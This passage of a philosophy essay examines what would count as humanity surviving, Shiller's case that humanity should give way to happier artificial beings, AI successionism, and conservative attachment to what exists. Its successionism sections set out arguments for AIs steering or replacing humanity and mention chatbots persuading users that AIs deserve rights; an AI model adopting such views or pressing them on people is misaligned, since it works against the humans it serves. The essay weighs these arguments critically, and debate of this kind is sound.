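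Her analogy also gives Frick a good reply. A forester who values the forest has a reason to plant saplings only until there are enough trees to keep the forest healthy. Similarly, the value of humanity could give people a reason to have some children, but not to have as many as possible. Frick would still need to say how many people are enough, and that may have no precise answer.

He also describes a case in which humans live in separate generations, each of which starts from scratch and never learns that any other existed. The species survives, Frick says, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Each generation might reason well, make beautiful things and be happy, so it would seem to meet Finneron-Burns's definition. But however many people there were, nobody could finish a cathedral their grandparents had begun, or learn from an earlier generation's wars.

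Whether humanity survives seems to depend partly on how later people are connected to earlier ones. Philosophers have studied such connections most closely within a single person's life.

### Parfit on surviving as a person

Derek Parfit, whose idea Morton extended to the species, argued that the question "Will that person be me?" need not have a definite answer, though most people assume it must. Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, observed that no one expects such questions about nations or machines always to have an answer. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, gives the example of England before and after the Norman Conquest of 1066. Once we know how far its people, territory, culture and government continued, whether it was still the same nation depends on how much continuity we choose to require. Parfit (1973) wrote that the identity of nations is all-or-nothing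 "only in its logic", while "in its nature it has degrees", and he thought the same was true of people.

Parfit held that what matters in survival is a relation he called *Relation R*, rather than identity. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) describes this relation as a combination of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever its cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier plan. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. A woman of eighty may remember nothing about being six, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six.

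Weir uses uploading to explain why Parfit separated this relation from identity.

1. Suppose that identity consists in psychological continuity, and that a machine transfers your mental states to one computer. The upload is then you, and this is as good for you as ordinary survival.
2. Now suppose the machine transfers them to two computers. The uploads are two different people, so they cannot both be you, and neither has a better claim than the other. So neither of them is you.
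3. But the first upload is related to you exactly as it was when it was the only one. It would be absurd to welcome one upload and dread two as if they meant death.
4. So what mattered in the first case was the relation, and not the fact that the upload was you.

People who believe in an indivisible soul can reject the first step, since the soul might go to only one computer or to neither. Parfit did not believe in such souls. He thought it made sense to care about the relation, but less than people usually care about their own survival, and even less as the connections weaken.

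### Does this apply to a species?

In one way, Parfit's view is easier to accept for humanity than for a person. He explained personal identity by comparing people to nations, and humanity is more like a nation than a person is. Many people feel sure there is a deep fact about whether they will wake up tomorrow, but few feel that way about the boundary between *Homo sapiens* and its successors. If we knew everything about how a future population had descended from us, what it remembered and what it cared about, there might be nothing more to learn about whether it was really humanity.

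However, the links between generations differ from those within one life, because nobody born in 2300 will remember being one of us. Birth, teaching, books and institutions connect one generation to the next, and some of these connections can end while others continue. We can't learn from Parfit's view which of them matter most for a species.

An unbroken chain of parents and children connects us to fish that lived 400 million years ago, but hardly anyone would say that those fish have survived as us. So whether a species survives must depend on how similar its distant descendants are to it, as well as on the chain between them. Suppose each generation kept 99 per cent of what the previous one had inherited from people today. After a hundred generations, about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain. After five hundred, less than 1 per cent would remain, even though every child had closely resembled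 its parents.

Sauchelli starts from the related question of what sort of thing each of us is. *Animalists* hold that we are biological organisms. Supporters of the *psychological approach* hold that we are minds or selves, which our organisms support. The two sides disagree about a case in which the environment gets so bad that people have to gradually replace their bodies with artificial parts, keeping only the upper part of the brain, or the nervous system, biological. They may even decide to return to bodies like ours later. An animalist has to say that we went extinct, because the original organisms did not last. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and thinks they should prefer the psychological approach.

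That approach may also allow a conscious AI with the right kind of mental life to be one of us, if the mental states that make us what we are do not require living tissue. Sauchelli doubts that any current system qualifies, because it is unclear whether the relevant kind of consciousness can exist in digital form. If memory is essential to our survival, the approach also implies that erasing everyone's memories would threaten our existence even if our bodies were unharmed.

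But knowing what sort of thing we are does not settle what would continue humanity. If we are minds, a conscious creature on a distant planet may be the same sort of thing as us, but its existence would not mean that humanity had survived. To continue humanity, an artificial mind would also need the right connection to us.

Sauchelli makes a fair criticism of Finneron-Burns's insistence on human bodies. Someone who wants to base decisions on kinship with our own species has to explain why it should matter so much, not just say that it may matter to us.

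Finally, humanity might split. Suppose half of all people upload themselves, the other half remain biological, and each group claims to be the true continuation of humanity. In *A Structural Framework for Succession*, Shkrob (2026) examines such disputes mathematically, for biological and institutional lineages as well as AI systems. If two descendants have interchangeable places in the structure used to represent their history, any rule based only on that structure must treat them alike, so a reason for preferring one must come from elsewhere. Only one of the two groups here has living bodies, so they are not interchangeable. But we cannot learn from the history of the split whether bodies should count for more than, say, an unbroken musical tradition. On Parfit's view, we would not have to choose, because both groups could continue much of what matters.

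### Four possible futures

*Homo sapiens* no longer exists in any of the following four futures. In the first, natural selection and small genetic changes chosen by parents produce a new species over 300,000 years. In the second, everyone uploads, as in Hanson's scenario, but no biological humans remain. In the third, people build artificial minds and raise them on human languages, stories and arguments, then die out over several centuries. In the fourth, long after the last human has died, a self-copying mining program on an asteroid evolves into a society of minds that has never encountered a human idea. For simplicity, all these beings are conscious in these examples.

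The table compares them by four kinds of continuity. Biological continuity is descent through reproduction. Psychological continuity means that minds continue to work much as ours do and, in some cases, keep a particular person's memories. Cultural continuity means passing down knowledge, art and institutions. Evaluative continuity means that later values develop from ours, as Morton wanted the values of his better successors to do.

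| Future | Biological | Psychological | Cultural | Evaluative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow genetic change | Unbroken, though the species changes | Strong from one generation to the next, perhaps weak over the whole period | Unbroken, but little of today's culture may remain | Uncertain, because values may drift |
| Uploading | None | Strong at first, including personal memories | Strong at first | Strong at first, unless someone edits the minds |
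| Artificial heirs raised in human culture | None | Partial: some human ways of thinking, but nobody's memories | Strong at first | Depends on what they learn and what they make of it |
| Unrelated artificial minds | None | None, except by coincidence | None | None, except by coincidence |

Humanity has survived in none of these futures if it is just the species, and only in the first if it includes biological descendants. Bostrom's definition would probably count all four, since even the mining program came from Earth. Ord's would too, if the minds that evolved from the program were moral agents, because people built the original machine. Counting all four seems much too generous, because almost nothing of humanity would have continued in the society on the asteroid, even if that society was a good one.

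In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of emulated minds, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. He asks whether they would still be human in some meaningful sense, and thinks the answer depends on why we care about human survival. For people who want to conserve something valuable that already exists, it should matter how closely these minds resemble people today, mentally and physically. Others may care mainly about how good the values that govern the future will be, and could accept descendants who are very unlike us, "provided that they become alien for the right reasons", which for Mogensen means through changes in values that could be ratified.

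Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is need not prefer slow genetic change to uploading. An upload made next century would still remember a human childhood, while our biological descendants in 300,000 years might share only their ancestry with us. But uploads could also change much sooner, because a typical upload would experience about a hundred human generations' worth of time in under three years.

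For people who care most about values, the artificial heirs may be a better prospect than either. Parents who adopt a child pass on a language, a sense of humour and some idea of how to treat other people, and few people would say the family has ended because the child has different genes. The comparison is imperfect, because an adopted child is born with a human mind ready to learn these things. The makers of an artificial heir would have to make sure it could learn them too, and even then it might learn to talk about kindness without caring about it.

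These disagreements matter less for disasters in the near future because, as Mogensen notes, the sooner humanity might die out, the less likely we are to face such hard cases. If a pandemic killed everyone next year, humanity would have ended by almost any of these definitions.

Theories of personal identity matter a great deal for uploading, partly because uploading might kill the people who choose it. If animalists are right that each of us is a living organism, a person whose brain is destroyed in the scan dies, however well the upload remembers her life. A whole population could upload in the belief that it was escaping death, and the uploads could carry on its languages, friendships and values. Much of humanity would have survived even though everyone who uploaded had died.

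## Should humanity give way to beings with better lives?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) argues that humanity should bring itself to an end so that artificial beings with better lives can have the planet's resources. People who upload themselves hope to live on in a new form, but no one would survive the replacement Shiller proposes. He thinks carrying it out would be good, not merely tolerable.

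### The case for replacement

The argument has six steps.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. These minds could be conscious, fall in love and write novels.
2. It will be fairly easy to build them without human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Their lives could therefore be much better than human lives.
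4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that keep humans alive would do more good if they went to artificial beings.
5. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the *Future Beneficence Principle*.
6. So once people can design such beings, they should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them. This is the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*.

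Shiller mostly takes the first two steps for granted. He does say that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, people could build creatures that act just as we do, and it would be hard to deny that these creatures have experiences. Evolution left humans with defects because it favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. A designer who aimed at happiness should be able to do better.

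### From avoiding harm to doing good

The Future Beneficence Principle is the main moral premise. Shiller derives it from a more widely accepted principle that a generation should not make itself better off if doing so makes later generations worse off by much more.

The *non-identity problem* is already a puzzle for that principle. If a country keeps burning coal, its people will take different jobs, meet different partners and have different children than if it stopped. The people who suffer from the heat in 2200 would otherwise never have existed. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the coal made them worse off. Yet burning it still seems wrong, apparently because stopping would have led to a generation with better lives.

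Shiller then asks why it should be wrong to choose a worse-off generation but optional to choose a better-off one. One answer is that people who burn coal do harm, while people who fail to help only allow a worse result. Shiller is suspicious of this distinction because he thinks much of its appeal comes from the difference between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it, and people who burn coal do not intend to hurt anyone. Another answer is that lowering well-being is worse than failing to raise it. But when each choice produces different people, neither choice raises or lowers anyone's well-being. The choice is between two possible populations, so a rule against choosing the worse-off one is also a rule in favour of choosing the better-off one.

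A critic could reply that one of these populations would have come about anyway, and that only a departure from it needs justification. Shiller says in a footnote that there may be no such default when the future depends so heavily on what people choose. That seems hasty, because people will go on having children if nobody does anything unusual.

He also points out that nearly every large policy will do both good and harm in the distant future. If only the harm counted, almost nothing would be permissible, so the good must have some moral weight. This is true, but a benefit can justify a harm without being something that people ought to produce. The benefits of a vaccine trial justify giving volunteers sore arms, but that does not mean every healthy adult should volunteer.

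Shiller's principle resembles the philosopher Julian Savulescu's proposal that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks it makes no moral difference if the best available child is made of silicon. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that one of the premises is false. Shiller allows for that, and says sceptics should then work out which premise to reject.

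He does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide. Under his proposal, humanity would dwindle as people had fewer children, or would end with a generation that raised artificial children instead. He would not bar anyone from having natural children. He claims only that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" to do, and he leaves open whether those who refuse to take part do anything wrong.

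The principle also requires that living people lose little. Shiller thinks the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial descendants. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that people would lose interest in much of what they value if they knew humanity was about to die out. Artificial descendants might console an astronomer, because they could continue the work, but they would do less to console someone studying a hereditary human disease, because soon there would be no one left to have it.

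The limits also make extinction unlikely. If even a few million people went on having children, humanity would survive.

### How sure would we have to be that they are conscious?

Suppose a planet can support either ten billion humans or ten billion artificial beings. On some scale of welfare, each human life scores 6 and each artificial life scores 9. The humans' total is 60 billion. The artificial beings' total is 90 billion if they are conscious and zero if they are not, because then their lives are neither good nor bad for anyone. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, their expected total is 90*p* billion. Replacement has the higher expected total only when

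90*p* > 60, or *p* > 2/3.

At a probability of 50 per cent, replacement has an expected total of 45 billion, which is worse than keeping the humans. At 80 per cent, the expected total is 72 billion, which is better.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If medicine raised human welfare to 8, the probability of consciousness would have to exceed 89 per cent. But if each artificial being needed only a tenth of the resources a human needs, the planet could hold 100 billion of them, and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. Someone who cared only about the expected total might then favour replacement while believing that it would very probably leave a world with nobody in it. This is a reason to doubt that the expected total is all that matters.

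Because extinction is permanent, it would also be worth finding out first whether the beings are conscious. Suppose the probability that they are is 80 per cent and scientists could settle the question within one generation. Replacing humanity immediately gives an expected total of 72 billion in every generation. Waiting gives 60 billion in the first generation and an expected 84 billion in each later one, since people would replace humanity only if the beings proved to be conscious (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84). Over a hundred generations, the expected total is 8,376 billion with waiting and 7,200 billion with immediate replacement.

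If nobody could ever find out, waiting would gain us nothing. Shiller thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know. But he warns that people who reject his argument only because of this doubt have not answered the moral question, and may have to face it if the science of consciousness improves.

### Flaws, repairs and variety

Shiller answers three objections. The most familiar is that imperfections give human lives depth. He agrees that overcoming obstacles makes a life better, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. He points out that parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that solvency will mean more to them later. And if some flaws are good for us, he adds, designers could include them, even insecurities that ruin most of a creature's romances.

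This would give the creatures a new kind of grievance. Nobody is to blame for insecurities that come from evolution and bad luck, but the creatures could blame the engineer who decided that some loneliness would be good for them.

Critics may also say that people should improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build a good life from scratch than to repair bodies and minds that evolved for other purposes. He adds that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. But if human lives could be as good as artificial ones, the only reason for replacement would be that the planet could hold more artificial beings. Many people who want future lives to go well don't think there have to be as many lives as possible.

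Finally, humans might be worth keeping for the sake of variety, as gorillas and blue whales are. Shiller says that artificial beings could be far more varied than humans, who have already destroyed much natural variety. He also questions whether it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more diverse. He says a token number of humans in small communities would be enough if variety did require them, but this concession means humanity would not go extinct.

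### Does extinction matter in itself?

Torres, a critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, sorts philosophical views about human extinction into three groups. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only to the extent that dying out involves suffering or cuts lives short. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad because of what would be missing afterwards, such as future happiness, science and art. *Pro-extinctionists* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most oppose killing anyone.

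Shiller is a pro-extinctionist, but his reasons are unusual. David Benatar, the best-known pro-extinctionist, thinks coming into existence is always a harm. He wants people to stop having children, and by the same reasoning he should oppose making artificial beings unless they could never suffer. Shiller thinks human lives can be good, but he wants humanity to end because beings with better lives could use the resources.

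People with equivalence views would see nothing bad in the gradual, voluntary extinction that Shiller describes, but many of them would reject his Future Beneficence Principle. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, held that people have no duty to keep humanity going, because nobody is worse off for never having been born. By the same reasoning, nobody would be worse off if the artificial beings were never built. But this reasoning makes it hard to explain what is wrong with burning the coal, since doing so does not make the people of 2200 worse off.

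Further-loss views can support either side. Someone who regrets the loss of future happiness should welcome successors who are happier than we are. Someone who regrets the end of human art might accept successors who continued it, but not ones who didn't care about it. Shiller can find nothing valuable in humans that successors could not replace, except that undirected nature produced them, and he thinks it is arbitrary to treat that as a chief virtue.

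### Would their lives be better?

Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* (2019), questions whether anyone can know that posthuman lives would be better than ours. He criticizes Bostrom and other transhumanists, not Shiller, but if he is right, Shiller also has to give up the claim that artificial lives would be better.

Vaccari argues that we can call posthuman life better than ours only if we share enough values with posthumans to compare the two. But a posthuman society would result from countless decisions by people who wanted different things, and nobody can say what it would be like. Vaccari concludes that such an unknown future cannot give us a reason to do anything. He adds that this counts equally against people who reject enhancement because they predict a terrible posthuman future.

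Greater abilities do not guarantee better lives either. Vaccari borrows the example of Cynthia, who has great empathy and emotional intelligence. She could have been a kind social worker, but she is a con artist who sells nonexistent properties to vulnerable retirees.

Bostrom suggests that posthumans might realise values we already hold but don't fully understand, as a music lover might value a Bach mass he has never heard. Vaccari, using an example from Agar, replies that posthumans with a keen sense of smell might treasure the scent of dog excrement, but that this gives us no reason to value it now or to alter our children so that they will.

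Vaccari's criticism works well against promises of unimaginable bliss, but less well against Shiller's more ordinary examples, since we can already tell that a life without dementia or joint pain would be better in those respects. The claim that an unknown cannot be a reason is also too strong, since parents save for a baby's education without knowing what the child will study.

But uncertainty can remove the advantage of replacement. If the artificial beings are equally likely to have welfare of 9 or 3, their expected welfare is 6, the same as the humans'. Replacement would then offer no expected gain even if they were certainly conscious, and any doubt about their consciousness would make it an expected loss.

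### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make a weaker proposal in *Human Extinction and AI*. They think humanity has intrinsic value and that people should try to preserve it, but they also want people to prepare artificial successors in case climate change or incurable viruses make extinction unavoidable.

The model for this is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot, Klara, can learn to imitate her sick daughter well enough to take her place. The successors would learn to copy the voices, knowledge, affections and habits of particular people. This would work only if the disaster were slow or people had built the robots beforehand.

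Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious but would still preserve part of humanity's value. The robots could keep gaining knowledge and could treat one another well, even without moral feelings. They might also restart life from chemicals and eventually bring back beings like us.

Not everyone could be copied, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that voters could agree on this, so they would leave the decision to a machine-learning algorithm, though voters could first agree to use it. They hope the algorithm would be less biased than people. But its builders would have to choose the data and define what counts as a good successor, and people would disagree about those choices too.

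Successors created as insurance against human extinction do not have to be better than humans, because the alternative is a world with neither. The two-thirds threshold in the earlier example therefore does not apply. Any chance that the successors were conscious and had good lives would make them better than nothing, although it might not justify the cost.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler asks whether people should spend that effort on preventing extinction instead. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent. One project would reduce it to 9 per cent, and another would prepare 100 million successors with welfare of 9 each. Counting only one generation's welfare, the first project adds 1 per cent of humanity's 60 billion, or 600 million. The second adds at most 10 per cent of 900 million, or 90 million. Preparing successors might do better in the long run if they could multiply.

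Erler also doubts that the plan would work if the threat came from a hostile superintelligent AI. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of successors might hold off such an AI. Erler replies that friendly machines able to do that should also be able to stop the AI from killing everyone. But he accepts that making no plans for the worst case could be irresponsible.

Erler's main concern is what successors would be worth if they had no experiences. On some theories, a person could survive as an unconscious machine with the right memories and desires, and could even continue to have goods such as knowledge. Erler thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even one with encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at the piano. A sleepwalker's novel might be worth having if someone conscious could read it, but there would be no conscious readers in the world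 he is discussing. He concludes that the proposal would be much stronger if the successors were conscious.

### Worthy successors

Shiller wrote for other philosophers, but Daniel Faggella, who organised the symposium in New York, is trying to build a movement. His podcast, The Trajectory, has a long series called Worthy Successor, in which he and his guests discuss which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". His essay on the idea is subtitled "The Purpose of AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most mental work. He accepts some restraint, and in TechTarget's interview *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* he says he wants the right amount of regulation.

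Unlike Shiller, Faggella cares less about how happy the successors would be than about how far their powers would exceed ours. He calls what he wants to see grow "potentia", and describes a successor that stands "above man as man is above rodents". Most people think humans matter more than mice, but they do not think a brilliant person matters more than an average one. If ability does not raise moral status among humans, Faggella has to explain why it would raise the status of successors more capable than us.

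By a standard based on power, a very capable mind could also qualify even if it felt nothing or was cruel. One critic of successionism points out that similar standards fail at extremes. By one mathematical measure, for example, random noise has the greatest complexity. The same critic imagines someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones because the result would be greener and have more birds. Readers replied that a forest could be better than today's, with bigger trees, more species and no mosquitoes. The parable is a good warning against judging a thing by one or two features, but it does not show that nothing could be better than humanity.

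Successionists also tend to conflate the proposal that AIs should make the important decisions with the proposal that AIs should be the only beings left. If AIs had better judgement, that would be some reason to let them decide, but humans could live on under their rule. There would be some reason to create more AIs if they had better lives, but that wouldn't be a reason to put them in charge.

Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label draws attention away from people who reject successionism but still want posthumans to take over. They hope to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres distinguishes a *coexistence view*, on which ordinary humans would live alongside posthumans, from a *replacement view*, on which ordinary humans would disappear, but finds coexistence implausible because posthumans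 would have no use for a species that took up resources they could use better.

That is a serious risk, but powerful beings do not always destroy what they have no use for. People spend money protecting whales, and even Shiller would allow a few human communities to remain. Torres may be right that coexistence would fail, but someone who sincerely hopes for it does not want humanity to die out, even if their prediction is wrong.

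### Utilitarians in AI companies

*Total utilitarians* want the greatest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, says they are common in AI companies and more dangerous than *accelerationists*, who want to maximise intelligence and energy use. If AIs could turn each watt into more pleasure than humans can, total utilitarians should want AIs to have nearly everything. Philosophers have long discussed such beings, which they call "utility monsters", usually as an objection to utilitarianism.

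The commentary cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5 per cent because AIs would be fitter to survive. His figures do not come from a survey. The commentary also lists personal connections between AI companies and effective altruism, a movement close to utilitarianism, but concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction. It raises the concern that they might accept a risk of extinction for the sake of a vast number of happy AIs.

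The commentary also criticises a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that would leave humans 0.01 per cent of all resources, which it compares to keeping humans in a terrarium. How bad this would be depends on how much there is to divide. On Earth alone, it would confine all humans to an area about the size of Connecticut. But the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and 0.01 per cent of those would be at least ten million.

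The commentary instead recommends *Eigenism*, the view that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This view rejects the impartiality that makes the fourth step of Shiller's argument persuasive. In the example with ten billion beings on each side, even someone certain that the artificial beings were conscious would reject replacement if they gave each artificial life less than two thirds of the weight of a human one. With 100 billion artificial beings, the weight would have to be below about 7 per cent. Eigenists would also have to care a good deal about artificial beings who grew up among humans and loved them. Whether people may give any extra weight to their own kind is also disputed.

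### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism relieves AI developers' unease about their work. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit adds that people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete and that nobody wants to be on the wrong side of history. Successionists can draw on already popular ideas, such as contempt for humanity, guilt about the environment and the hope of extending moral concern to new groups.

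None of this bears on whether humanity should give way. A reader objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' views by their psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. The objection seems right. Opponents of successionism have motives too, including wanting to stay alive, and Shiller suggests that attachment to our own existence biases us against his conclusion.

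Kulveit does give some direct arguments in an appendix. He writes that humans could become far wiser, both individually and together, so any decision to hand over the world should wait until they have. This fits the earlier calculation, in which waiting did better because people learned something before they acted. He also warns against treating success at persuasion as progress in moral philosophy. Some chatbots have already convinced users that AIs deserve rights, and a system can be good at winning sympathy without being conscious.

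He is less convincing when he says that extinction would betray the generations who struggled to get us here, because they also struggled for kings and gods that we have since abandoned.

Kulveit points out that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but then rely on the much bolder claim that the kinds likely to happen unless someone prevents them would be good. Shiller argues only for the modest claim. In the succession he defends, conscious, kind and happy beings replace people who chose to make way for them. If companies racing one another built machines that displaced humanity, nobody would have shown that the machines had good lives, and few people would have agreed to be replaced.

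## Is attachment to humanity as it is a reason or a prejudice?

Someone could accept everything Shiller says about how good artificial lives might be and still not want humanity to be replaced by them. Her only reason might be that she is attached to human beings and would like them to go on. Shiller thinks such attachments bias us, but several philosophers hold that people can have good reason to keep something they value even when they could replace it with something better.

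### Cohen's case for keeping things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was a lifelong socialist, but in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) he defended *value conservatism*, "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. One of his examples is someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this wrongly treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty.

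Cohen offered three grounds for the bias. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value in it. They can value it because of its special relation to them, as Cohen valued his favourite pencil eraser, though he knew it was unremarkable. And they have to accept some things as given, because they should not try to shape the whole world to their own aims. He found an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant, and illustrated it with a man who slowly replaces the fleshy parts of his body with artificial ones.

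Humanity is a particular thing with its own history. Another species might paint better pictures, but it would not be the species that painted the caves at Lascaux. Frick's claim that humanity has final value is close to this idea. People who care about humanity also have a personal reason for their attachment, since they belong to it, but an impartial judge from another planet would give that reason no weight.

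The idea of accepting the given is harder to apply. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, counts human nature and our natural talents as part of the given, and thinks people should appreciate what is good in the world before they try to improve it. But he also wants them to oppose evil and reform what needs reforming, so they still have to decide which parts of human nature to leave alone. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, thinks it is reasonable that LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who write on gene therapy, are simply dissatisfied with violent aggression and would like to moderate it. He adds that evolution may have produced "a species whose nature is to seek to change itself", in which case people who leave human nature alone are suppressing part of it.

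Cohen's conservative bias covers only things that have value, which excludes injustice, so he could want to keep an old college as it was and still want to abolish the exploitation of workers. This limit matters for humanity because much of what a future society might get rid of, such as cruelty and servitude, was never worth keeping. But McPherson argues that Cohen's conservatism conflicts with his *luck egalitarianism*, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. For example, nobody chooses their genes, so a luck egalitarian has a reason to correct the disadvantages they cause, perhaps by editing them, while someone who accepts the given has a reason to leave them alone.

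### Is this just status quo bias?

The philosopher Jacob Nebel argued in a 2015 article that favouring the status quo can be rational, because people can have reason to keep existing things of value. A widow who will not swap her husband's chipped mug for a new one is not making a mistake. She can also pass the reversal test. She would refuse both a worse mug and a better one because she wants to keep that particular mug, not because she believes its quality is ideal.

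This defence works less well for a quantity, such as a lifespan of 80 years. Someone who opposes changing it to either 60 or 100 cannot say that they are attached to the number as they might be to an heirloom. They might be attached to a way of life that depends on it, in which grandparents grow old and younger people take over their work. So it matters whether conservatism can justify preserving a way of life, and not only a particular object such as a mug.

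In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three versions of the view. On Cohen's version, which Nebel calls *existential conservatism*, we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. McPherson uses the same name for his own, more general attitude of appreciation.

Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about the value in them, but he denies that this gives us enough reason to favour old things over new ones. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses but gains another may have little to regret. We also have no reason to make a sandcastle last forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one.

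Existential conservatism also favours whatever currently exists. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the result had some value, existential conservatives would have a reason to preserve it and no conservative reason to bring the old college back. Similarly, the principle would favour humans until they were replaced and their successors from then on, even if someone could still undo the change.

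O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) instead argues that the examples Cohen relied on do not support his view over ordinary theories of value. O'Brien proposes a better test, which compares two histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed today. In the second, the same thing comes into existence today and lasts forever. Both histories contain the same amount of it, so someone who prefers the second seems to object to destruction itself. O'Brien thinks people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the second, but also suggests that judgements that look conservative may have another explanation.

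Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, grants the intuition but doubts that it explains much. Cohen said that everyone sane is conservative to some extent, but a person could be indifferent between the two histories without giving anyone reason to doubt their sanity. Most people's loyalty to what they have is probably less abstract than a preference between histories.

### Valuing things, and what is good for them

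In Samuel Scheffler's version, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something partly means being attached to it, and Scheffler thinks people can only be attached to things they are acquainted with, which rules out a replacement that does not exist yet. This explains why people favour the old college over the rock label even after the change, since they have had no time to grow fond of the label.

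Nebel thinks this view is too narrow because it leaves out reasons to preserve things we don't value ourselves. He does not value opera, but he believes it would be wrong to let it disappear if he could easily save it. He says the same of wilderness that no human has ever seen. Humanity is less likely to be left out, since billions of people value it. But a successionist who felt no attachment to humanity would have no attitudinal reason of his own to preserve it, only a reason not to hurt the people who are attached to it.

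Nebel's own proposal is *object-affecting conservatism*, the view that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve them when and because lasting is good *for them*. He contrasts this with treating goodness like mass, none of which is lost when someone swaps one three-gram weight for another. If someone kills a happy woman and creates an equally happy one, the dead woman has lost the rest of her life, and nothing that happens to the new woman gives it back. Nebel also accepts the common view that nobody is better off for having come into existence. So caring about people for their own sakes gives us a reason to keep them alive, but no reason to create more of them.

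Nebel's argument is a strong one against killing people to make room for happier beings, but it is much weaker against Shiller, who wants nobody to be killed. If people stopped having children, no existing person would need to die sooner, and the children they did not have would not be worse off. To object on Nebel's grounds, we would have to say that extinction is bad for humanity itself.

### Can a species be worth keeping?

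Nebel is inclined to think that things can go well or badly for friendships, ecosystems and works of art. If a friendship is better off for lasting longer, humanity might be too. But he also says that prolonging a performance beyond its proper end may do it no good. We do not know whether humanity has a proper end, or what that end would be.

It is also unclear whether turning into something else would be bad for humanity. Growing up is not usually bad for a child, even though no child remains afterwards. If humanity can develop in a similar way, becoming posthuman might be good for it, and object-affecting conservatives would then have no reason to prevent the change.

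Conservatism may be more plausible when applied to ways of life. A college is partly a way of doing things that successive members keep up, and Cohen cared about that as well as the buildings. Nebel imagines people losing the capacity for sexual pleasure but becoming better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, and feeling better overall. He thinks we could reasonably regret the loss. The attachment here is to a kind of experience rather than one particular sensation, and a kind can disappear even when every individual is doing well.

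Many objections to posthuman futures express a wish to preserve certain human experiences. Someone might want there always to be people who fall in love, or laugh at funerals, without thinking that a world with such people has the greatest possible value. This is a reason to keep those experiences going, but it does not require *Homo sapiens* to keep its present genes. An upload who could love would be a better successor than a biological descendant who could not.

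### Attachment and its limits

Quigley explains conservatism more simply. People spend time and attention on the things in their lives and become attached to them, whether or not the things are especially valuable. Losing them hurts, which is a reason to favour an object that somebody is attached to over one that nobody is attached to.

This account appeals to familiarity where Scheffler's appeals to acquaintance. People can stay familiar with a childhood home long after its demolition, which is why they may want to rebuild it, and the wish fades as the familiarity does. They can even become attached to something that has never existed. Quigley thinks that if a woman has spent years designing her dream house, it would be better to build her that house than a different one that is slightly better.

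If attachment to humanity as it is gives people a reason to preserve it, a transhumanist who has planned and longed for a posthuman future since his youth may have the same kind of reason to bring that future about. More people are attached to human life as it is, and usually far more deeply, but the difference is one of degree.

Attachments could still be a weakness people should try to overcome. Quigley replies that someone who accepts nothing as given will probably be miserable. A man who is always ready to leave his wife for a woman with slightly better qualities will not have a happy marriage, even if he does find such a woman and marries her. People need some tendency to be content with what they have.

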